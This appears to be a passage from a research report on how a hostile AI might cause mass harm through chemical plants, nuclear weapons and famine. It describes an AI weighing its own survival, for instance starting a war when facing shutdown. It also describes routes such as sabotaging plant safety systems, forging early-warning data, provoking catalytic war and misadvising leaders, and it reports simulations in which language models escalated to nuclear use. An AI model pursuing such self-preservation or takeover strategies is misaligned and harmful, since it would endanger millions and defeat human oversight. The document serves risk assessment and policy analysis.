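On 16 March 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja. Arias (2019), then head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, called it the most lethal chemical attack on civilians in history. The American consulate in Erbil, quoted in Kurdistan Chronicle, put the toll at over 5,000 dead and another 10,000 injured. Iraq had a chemical industry and an air force, and the town could not defend itself. The victims had no masks, and the cellars where many of them hid from the bombs gave little protection against gas. Even so, most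 of the town's tens of thousands of residents survived.

The Tokyo subway attack of March 1995 is the best evidence of what a private group can do. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, released a nerve agent on rush-hour trains. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*. Older accounts give 13 deaths because the last victim died in 2020, as ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* explains. The cult had money, trained chemists and its own production site, and it chose crowded, enclosed carriages. It also had experience from an attack nine months earlier, aimed at judges in the town of Matsumoto, which killed eight people.

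*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on insiders to examine the cult's difficulties in trying to make chemical and biological weapons. Few groups have got as far as the cult did. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, reports that most cases of chemical terrorism involve only an interest in chemical weapons or an attempt to make them.

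People can also limit the harm from a poison by removing its source, which would not end an epidemic. Kazumasa Takahashi, a subway worker, collapsed while taking one of the cult's bags off a train and died without regaining consciousness. Some survivors told ABC News that he had saved lives.

The fourth case was an accident. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and an official count in 2006 recorded more than 550,000 injuries. Campaigners and some researchers put the eventual death toll at 15,000 or more. The gas reached people asleep in crowded, poorly sealed houses beside the plant, and almost none had any warning or knew what to do.

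The Bhopal leak killed hundreds of times as many people as the Tokyo attack, although nobody had made a weapon. The cult had to produce its poison in secret and carry it to the victims, whereas the company in Bhopal had stored a dangerous chemical next to a city for years. Existing chemical plants might therefore matter more than any new substance to a hostile AI without laboratories or followers.

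### Industrial chemicals as a standing hazard

Modern economies keep large amounts of toxic material near people for ordinary purposes such as water treatment, refrigeration and fertiliser production. The European Union's rules on major accidents cover about 12,000 industrial sites. The main US accident-prevention programme covers a similar number, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2024 that about 131 million people, more than a third of the US population, lived within three miles of one of its sites.

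Many of these sites could do only limited harm, but in 2003 the audit office of the US Congress, using EPA data, reported that a worst-case release at any one of 123 American plants could put more than a million people at risk. Each plant's figure includes everyone in a full circle around it, while a real cloud drifts downwind and covers only part of that circle. The worst case also assumes bad weather and the failure of most safeguards. The number of people at risk is therefore far higher than the number likely to die, even in a severe accident.

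OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of 15 experts, lists cyber threats to chemical facilities among the new security concerns that AI raises. There is at least one serious precedent. In 2017, intruders installed malicious software in the safety controls of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut itself down as designed and released nothing, but the intruders had reached equipment whose only purpose was to prevent disasters.

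AI could weaken the proportional rule. A human group would need perhaps ten times as many people to sabotage ten plants as to sabotage one, but copies of an AI could work on many plants at once, and the poison would already be in place. However, plants differ in their equipment, many have mechanical safeguards that no software controls, and after the first few disasters operators elsewhere would disconnect their systems or empty their tanks.

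Even a thousand simultaneous chemical disasters, each matching the higher estimate of 15,000 deaths at Bhopal, would kill 15 million people, less than 0.2% of humanity. The destruction would also cut off chemicals that power stations, water plants and chip factories use, so an AI that relied on those facilities would damage its own supplies.

Sabotage might also appeal to an AI because it can look like an accident. Union Carbide has always blamed the Bhopal leak on a disgruntled employee, while Indian investigators blamed the plant's design and neglect. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of causing death by negligence. People argued about the cause for decades despite thousands of witnesses and a plant full of physical evidence, so they might take a long time to recognise an AI's part in a similar event.

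The measures that would have saved lives in Bhopal work whatever causes a chemical release. Companies can store smaller amounts of toxic chemicals or switch to safer ones. Sirens and practised advice also help, since a closed room gives useful protection while a toxic cloud passes. The OPCW group recommended using AI simulations of chemical plants and accidents to train inspectors and emergency services.

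### Proposed molecules and working weapons

The best-known evidence about AI and chemical weapons comes from a small American drug company. Drug-discovery software proposes new molecules and predicts their effects, normally to help users avoid toxic ones. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes what happened when the company looked for toxicity instead, in an exercise that began as a thought experiment for a Swiss conference on security threats. The software proposed tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina, who worked at the company, told Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the exercise felt "a little surreal" because it was so much like the firm's normal work.

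King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the result a "wake-up call" for drug developers. The result was a fair warning about how easily a useful tool can serve the opposite purpose, but much weaker evidence that the tool had brought a weapon closer. The company made none of the molecules, so all of them were still predictions. Some might have been harmless, too unstable to keep or practically impossible to make. An attacker would have to find out which by experiment, then produce enough of the substance without dying in the process, store it and deliver it. Aum Shinrikyo used a molecule that chemists had known for more than fifty years, and it still had trouble with the later steps.

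A new molecule would still be easier to conceal. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, but routine inspections rely on lists of known substances. The OPCW group noted that thousands of relatives of known agents might be similarly lethal and fall outside those lists. It suggested that the organisation use the same kind of software to find these gaps before others do.

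Official concern has grown over the past two years. A September 2025 note on a workshop about chemical safety and security (OPCW, 2025) described both opportunities and risks from AI, and gave much attention to how poorer countries could share in the benefits. The 2026 report discusses misuse more. It concludes that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. Its 16 recommendations include tracking the companies that sell such tools and drawing up a list of warning signs. It also considers checks on users' identity.

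The group paid particular attention to laboratories that run experiments automatically or take orders over the internet. A customer of such a laboratory might never handle the materials, so authorities who watch for suspicious purchases would miss some of the activity. This partly answers the objection that designing a chemical is not the same as producing it. For now, though, these laboratories are mostly used for advanced research and typically make small samples. A small sample could be enough to murder one person but not to kill large numbers of people, because the harm is proportional to the amount of the chemical.

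The American defence official Cassandra Simmons-Brown warned at a conference in London that AI and automation were lowering the barriers to chemical weapons, according to the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*. She may well be right, and more attackers would mean more attacks, but lower barriers do not change how far the harm from each attack spreads.

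### Coercion and targeted killing

A hostile AI could not defeat humanity with poison, but the local reach of chemicals might make them more usable for smaller aims. They harm people while leaving most machinery intact, and they do not spread to workers in other countries. As long as an AI depended on human labour, chemicals would therefore be safer for it to use than a contagious weapon.

One such aim is local coercion. An AI that controlled a chemical plant could threaten the surrounding city, and the precedent of the Bhopal disaster would make the threat credible. The threat would lose force once residents left or engineers made the plant safe, so it would probably work best with a short deadline and a demand that officials could meet quickly.

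An attacker can also use chemical agents to kill a chosen individual. The *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in England in 2018, in an attack that endangered thousands and led to the death of a bystander, Dawn Sturgess. It also accuses Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 and says it is "highly likely" that a different poison killed him in 2024. These attacks needed little material, and the remaining doubt about how Navalny died suggests why an assassin might prefer poison to a gun. An AI could try to kill an official or an engineer in the same way, but it would need a person or a robot close to the victim, and most governments and companies can replace one person.

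## Nuclear weapons: how an AI could bring about their use

Thousands of nuclear weapons already exist, and Russia and the United States keep many of them ready to fire within minutes. A hostile AI would have to bypass the people who control the weapons or lead those people to use them. It would not have to develop or produce anything, as it would with a new pathogen or a poison.

### The arsenals and their direct effects

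*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement. The nine states had deployed about 4,012 warheads with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 of those on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

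*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that China had about 620 warheads and that the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by the end of the decade. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. The two countries had published data under the treaty, so outside estimates of their arsenals are now less certain.

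A nuclear explosion kills through blast, fire and radiation. The blast wave brings down buildings, while the flash burns exposed skin and starts fires that can merge into one. The Hiroshima bomb, equivalent to about 15,000 tons of TNT, burned roughly 12 square kilometres and killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Many modern warheads are 7 to 30 times as powerful, but the distance at which a blast flattens buildings grows only with the cube root of the explosive power. A weapon eight times as powerful therefore flattens buildings up to twice as far away, over four times the area.

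Explosions near the ground also throw up radioactive dust, or fallout, which the wind can carry for hundreds of kilometres. Its radiation weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate drops to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven, so it falls to a hundredth of its one-hour level after about two days and a thousandth after about two weeks. People who shelter in a basement for the first few days can avoid most of the dose.

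*Plan A*, a 2019 simulation by researchers at Princeton University, estimates 34 million deaths and 57 million injuries in the first few hours of a war between Russia and NATO, not counting later deaths from fallout. Lili Xia and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022) estimated 360 million direct deaths, about 4% of the world's population, in a larger war with 4,400 warheads.

Most people would survive the explosions because they live too far from any likely target. If every stockpiled warhead devastated a separate area of 150 square kilometres, more than ten times the area burned at Hiroshima, the total would be about 1.5 million square kilometres, or 1% of the Earth's land. That area could in principle include most large cities, but real war plans aim many warheads at missile silos and bases, and few or none at most of Africa and South America. Hunger would be the greater danger for people there,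 because soot from burning cities might block sunlight for years.

### Seizing launch authority

It would be harder for a real AI to take control of nuclear missiles and fire them itself, as a computer does in the *Terminator* films. Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, officers must confirm that the order is genuine, and at least two people must act together to carry it out. Many weapons have coded locks, and the networks that carry launch orders are separate from the public internet. One American system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. China is thought to store most of its warheads apart from their launchers, so people would have to move and fit them before anyone could fire them.

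Analysts generally think these barriers are strong, and the barriers were a main reason RAND judged in 2025 that AI could not currently cause nuclear use. Kristensen and Korda report that AI is commonly assumed to help mainly with maintenance, training and routine monitoring of nuclear forces, and not to choose targets or authorise launches. They add that every nuclear-armed state keeps its command systems highly secret. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on cyber defence for nuclear command.

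The barriers could weaken, because governments have some reasons to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts the system would have passed authority to a small crew in a bunker instead of firing by itself. Two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discussed on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. A government might also want automation for bargaining. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible, because humans have less power to call them off.

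An automated system that responds to signs of an attack without waiting for an order would make a hostile AI's task easier, because the AI would only need to produce convincing signs instead of impersonating a president.

### Corrupting warning and intelligence

Early-warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

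A hostile AI could get around doubts like Petrov's by faking a large attack during a real crisis, when people would be ready to believe in one. But for the false warning to pass a cross-check like the one in 1979, the AI would have to corrupt several independent systems at once, without any of their operators noticing beforehand.

Submarines provide further protection because a government that is confident its missile submarines would survive a first strike can wait after a warning to see whether anything explodes. Vaddi and McGuire also discussed whether future AI might make the oceans "transparent" by finding submarines reliably. Leaders who feared losing their submarines would have more reason to act on a warning before they could confirm it.

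Many governments cite the "human in the loop", a person who must approve any decision to launch, as the main safeguard. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) argues that this does little to prevent an unintended launch, which is the more realistic danger, because errors can spread through complex systems unnoticed and software can work faster than people can supervise it. The article proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, much as regulators do for accidents at civil nuclear plants, and test the whole system against it.

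Requiring a person to approve any launch does not rule out a mistaken one, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a country has three serious false alarms a year, and its leaders believe one in 10,000 of them and approve a launch. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in a century is then about 3%. If leaders came to trust the system more and believed one false alarm in 1,000, the chance would rise to about 26%.

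An AI might also alter satellite images, translations or intercepted messages over several months until a government believed that its rival was preparing to attack. Because nobody would have to decide within minutes, analysts would have time to find the fraud, but the government's suspicion would also have time to grow. The analysts' chance of finding the fraud probably depends on how many of them rely on the same AI tools.

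### Provoking two states into war

Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that a third party sets off. A hostile AI could try to start one with forged messages, sabotage that seemed to come from a rival, or an attack by armed groups it had secretly paid.

Several incidents between India and Pakistan have tested this idea. In November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Diplomats soon established that the minister had not made the call. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which protested but did not retaliate. In May 2025, the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire.

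These cases suggest that getting a nuclear-armed government's attention is easy, but getting it to use nuclear weapons is much harder. Leaders know that retaliation could destroy their own country, and they usually have several options short of nuclear use, including contacting the other side. The 2008 hoax caused trouble because a call got through without proper checks, and convincing imitations of voices and faces make those checks more important.

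However, an AI could keep trying, and could interfere with the conversations that normally calm a crisis. It is hard to judge how much this adds to the danger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He was talking about mistakes, and deliberate provocation by an AI is even more speculative.

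### Advising leaders badly

Governments might ask an AI for advice during a crisis. A hostile AI could then exaggerate a threat, leave out a peaceful option or insist that time was running out. It would not need to break into any system, and humans would still formally make the decision.

The main barrier is that leaders have other advisers and fear war themselves. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy rejected his military chiefs' advice to bomb Cuba. An AI adviser would have to persuade a leader despite similar disagreement, unless the other advisers had consulted the same AI. Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations if governments do not define which decisions are reserved for people.

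Keeping AI out of nuclear command would only partly prevent this. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for recent operations in Iran. A president deciding whether a conventional war was about to turn nuclear would read reports based on the same kind of analysis. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, warns more generally that AI may shorten the time people have to respond and make failures harder to correct.

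### Language models in simulated crises

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested how language models act as national leaders in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They used five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Every model escalated at least some conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it" and was the most violent of the five models.

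Those models are now old, and the game gave them little chance to learn about an opponent. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led nuclear-armed powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals.

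On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as descriptions without numbers. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental.

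In 95% of the games, at least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, meaning attacks with smaller weapons on military targets. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The table converts his percentages for each model into numbers of sides. Each model played 14 sides, because a game against itself counts twice.

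| Model | Reached tactical use | Reached strategic threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because the program's accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

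GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in one of six games and lost every contest against another model. With one, it reached that level every time and won 75%. A safety test with only open-ended crises would have made it look far more restrained than it was.

There are good reasons not to read these rates as forecasts. The scenarios rewarded winning, and some included a warning to the leader that the opportunity might not come again. One of the two leaders was designed to take risks. Nobody died when a model chose to attack, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He also acknowledges that deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't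 be fully separated from the effects of the scenarios' other features.

The 95% figure may also overstate deliberate use. It covers every side that reached or passed a certain rung on the scale, and one of the higher rungs is a threat. A model that jumped straight to threatening a strategic attack could therefore count as having used a tactical weapon. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and some of them may have moved a side to that rung or past it.

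Payne's tournament had no human players to compare the models with, but he cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave a simulated crisis between the United States and China to both language models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly influenced by the wording of the scenario.

The experiments are fairly good evidence that a language model can give dangerous advice without hostile intent, especially if someone tells it that time is short. They are much weaker evidence about a hostile AI, because a model in Payne's game did not risk losing any computers in the war it started.

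### Promises of human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed human control over nuclear decisions in a joint document for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp called the Lima statement a valuable first step that left much work to do. Vaddi recalled that nuclear officials had wondered why they needed to discuss AI when they had so many other problems.

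In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution specifically about the risks of AI in nuclear command. India told a UN meeting on 19 October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

President Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

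Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is much less firm. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. AI is not among the declaration's four points, which are nuclear war, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials.

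At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

These promises help most against an AI seizing launch authority, because a government that keeps them will make sure a launch physically requires people. They do little to prevent deception. An AI could trick a president into ordering an attack without the government breaking its promise, because a human would still have made the decision. The promises are also difficult to verify, since no state is likely to let a rival inspect the software in its command system.

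### Why an AI might hesitate

A large nuclear war would kill workers and destroy their machines, whereas an epidemic would leave the machines intact, at least at first. The war would probably hit the United States, Russia and Europe, and perhaps China. These places have many of the world's data centres and make much of the equipment that data centres and power grids need. A computer far from any explosion would still need electricity and spare parts, and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion could damage electrical equipment over a wide area.

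An AI that tricked governments into war would also leave them to choose the targets. Military planners might well aim at power stations, ports and the data centres that their enemy's forces used. The AI could try to start a small war far from its own computers, perhaps to distract governments that were about to act against it, but it could not be sure the war would stay small. In Payne's games, the other side usually responded to a nuclear move by escalating further, or at least did not retreat. Real leaders may be more cautious, but an AI that relied on their caution would be risking its existence.

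Some hostile AIs would have less reason to avoid starting a nuclear war. One that expected its operators to shut it down within hours would have little to lose, and one that wanted only destruction would not care what happened to its hardware. An AI might also wrongly believe that it could survive without human industry. An AI that planned to last and knew it depended on that industry would be in danger from a nuclear war whoever started it, so it would have a reason to help prevent one, even while it worked against human interests in other ways.

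## Famine: food supply after nuclear war or loss of industry

Hunger can kill many more people than the weapon that causes it, because a large share of humanity lives on grain grown hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Anything that cuts harvests across the main farming regions therefore endangers people far from any attack. A failed harvest would not directly harm computers, but a failed power grid would, and it could also cause harvests to fail.

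### A simple food balance

Let S be the grain in storage, H a normal year's harvest, f the share of the harvest that a disaster destroys and U a year's use. If the reduced harvest, (1 − f)·H, is smaller than U, storage runs out after T years, where

T = S / (U − (1 − f)·H)

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization described current food supplies as "generally ample" in its *Food Outlook* (FAO, 2026). It forecasts a cereal harvest of 2,999 million tonnes in 2026 and use of 2,971 million tonnes over the following season, according to WAM's *Global cereal stocks forecast to rise by 17.2 million tonnes in 2027* (2026). An Egyptian summary of the outlook, El Balad's *"معلومات الوزراء" يستعرض المؤشرات الدولية لتطورات أسواق الغذاء العالمية خلال عام 2026*, gives expected stocks of 360.6 million tonnes of wheat, 397.6 million of coarse grains such as maize, and 216.5 million of rice. These total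 about 975 million tonnes, slightly less than four months' use.

If the world's grain harvest halved, farmers would bring in about 1,500 million tonnes, 1,470 million less than the world uses in a year. Stored grain would cover that gap for about eight months.

People eat less than half of this grain. Animals eat much of the rest, and some becomes fuel. A kilogram of grain contains roughly 3,500 kilocalories, so a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day comes to about 200 kilograms a year. For 8.3 billion people that is 1,650 million tonnes, a little over half of current use. The table shows how long stored grain would last at the current rate of use and if all of it went to survival rations.

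| Fall in harvest | Months until shortfall, current use | Months until shortfall, survival rations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | none |
| 25% | 16 | none |
| 50% | 8 | 76 |
| 75% | 5 | 13 |
| 90% | 4 | 9 |

After a halved harvest, strict rationing could in principle make grain stocks last more than six years instead of eight months. The right-hand column assumes that nothing spoils, that farmers save no seed and that the whole world shares its grain from the first day. It also leaves out all other foods, some of which would still be available. The timing of the disaster matters too, because northern countries have the least grain in storage just before the summer harvest.

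Trade can fail even when the world has enough grain. By most estimates, China holds about half of all stored grain. FAO expects countries to trade 508 million tonnes of cereals this season, about a sixth of what the world uses, and many importers could not replace their share. WAM reported that stocks are growing largely because export disruptions have left more wheat in Russia and Ukraine, which makes the world total look better even though that wheat is harder to ship.

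Some people can also go hungry even when food reaches their country. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had almost as much rice as in earlier years without a famine, but that wartime prices had risen far beyond the wages of farm labourers. Historians dispute his supply figures, but few doubt that the people who starved were those who could not afford food.

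### Nuclear winter, step by step

In the early 1980s, scientists proposed that soot from a nuclear war could cool the whole planet, an effect called nuclear winter.

1. If enough of a city burns at once, the result is a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives a tall column of smoke upwards.
2. The smoke contains soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, soot can stay for years, and sunlight heats it and lifts it higher.
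3. High-altitude winds spread the soot around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools and rainfall decreases.
4. Crops grow slowly in the cold and dim light, and in some regions the season becomes too short for them to ripen.
5. Countries use up their reserves, exporters stop selling, and people starve in places that no bomb hit.

Lili Xia and colleagues modelled these steps for six hypothetical wars in a 2022 paper, which also gave the figure of 360 million direct deaths in a large war. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather in models of crops and sea fisheries, and then counted the calories left in each country. They assumed that each war begins on 15 May and that people eat all stored food in the first year, so they estimated hunger at the end of the second year.

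| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Size of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

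The first five wars are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between Russia and the United States with its allies. These calculations are the source of the often-repeated estimates that over 2 billion people could die after an India–Pakistan war and over 5 billion after a US–Russia war. The model uses a world population of 6.7 billion, the figure for 2010.

In the smallest war, cropland cools by up to 1.5 °C and the main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years. That alone would be the largest fall since FAO's records began in 1961. In the largest war, cropland cools by almost 15 °C and crop calories fall by about 90%. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5 °C cooler in the last Ice Age than it is today. Fishing could not make up the difference, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the calories people eat.

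### Where the billions come from

Xia and colleagues assume that each country keeps as many people as possible on survival rations and gives everyone else nothing. They also assume that half of the grain that animals now eat goes to people and that all international food trade stops.

The last assumption has a large effect. In the same model, stopping food trade in an ordinary year, without any war, would leave about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food from their own country. That is more than the total for the smallest war, in which redirected animal feed makes up some of the loss.

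If countries instead shared all food equally, households wasted none of it and people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even after the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot. The estimate of over 2 billion deaths therefore depends partly on a forecast of how governments would behave. The estimate for a US–Russia war depends much less on politics, because trade could not feed everyone once 90% of crop calories were lost.

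The model leaves out much of what farmers might do to adapt, such as planting hardier crops or cultivating new land in warmer places. It also leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinating insects, stronger ultraviolet light and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would reduce food production further. The larger India–Pakistan war scenarios seem too big for today's arsenals, since the two countries have about 350 warheads between them by recent estimates, and most are probably well below 100 kilotons.

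### The dispute over soot

The estimates also require the soot to reach the stratosphere, which is the most disputed step. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two studies of regional war and attributes their opposite conclusions to how they treat the source of the soot and the type of fire. A 2014 study by the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and two universities predicted a global nuclear winter. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), from the weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, simulated the fires in detail and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it.

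Alan Robock of Rutgers University, a co-author of Xia's paper, and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, ran for too short a time, and left out the heat that smoke clouds release when their moisture condenses. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos team tried a range of fuel loads, defended its light winds and short run, and agreed that condensation needed more research. The team accepted that its simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

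Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps, atmospheric scientists at Berkeley, found in 2022 that heat from condensing water vapor carries a firestorm's smoke into the stratosphere, and that moderately humid air provides enough of this heat. The finding is a serious problem for simulations that use dry air, but it does not show that concrete cities would produce firestorms.

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, tested how the climate effects depend on the amount of fuel. With 10 kilograms of burned material per square metre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate hardly changed. With 160 kilograms and fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work. The disagreement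 is therefore partly about how much there is to burn in a modern city and how much of it burns after a blast has turned it into rubble, both of which people could measure.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, did not judge which of the competing estimates was right. The committee did no modelling of its own. It found that the material available to burn in cities is poorly known, that fire models perform poorly in built-up areas, and that uncertainty grows with every step from explosion to famine. It also suggested that a country would more plausibly use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Its scenario for a major war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's largest scenario.

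*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) points out that university scientists have generally found severe cooling while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it, and that this division dates from the 1980s. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in a usable arsenal has affected their judgement. He may be right, but many of the university scientists openly want disarmament, and neither motive is evidence about how high smoke would rise. A UN panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

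The number of deaths is nearly as uncertain as the amount of soot. Xia's smallest war produces about a tenth as much soot as the largest India–Pakistan war, and leaves about a tenth as many people without food. A regional war might therefore have little effect on the world's climate, or might starve more than a billion people. A mild outcome is less likely after a very large war. Even if only a tenth of the soot in Xia's US–Russia war reached the stratosphere, that would be 15 million tonnes, close to the amount in the scenario where 926 million people go without food.

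### Losing electricity, fuel and fertiliser

A breakdown of industry could also cause famine, even without soot or a change in the weather. Modern farms need diesel for tractors, electricity for irrigation pumps, and fertiliser and pesticides from large factories. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what would happen to harvests if electricity failed worldwide and stayed off. They name four possible causes: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude, a severe solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so frightening that essential staff stay at home.

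The researchers divided the world's cropland into cells about nine kilometres across and measured how yields vary with irrigation, machinery, nitrogen and pesticides, after allowing for climate and soil. They then reduced those inputs to the levels that would remain after the catastrophe. In their scenario, farms still have fuel in the first year, but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides. From the second year they have no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticides, so cattle pull the ploughs and provide manure.

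| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yield losses are largest where farming is most industrial. Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75% of their yields, while the average loss in Africa is about 26%. Soybeans do fairly well at first because they take nitrogen from the air, but their yields later fall for lack of machinery.

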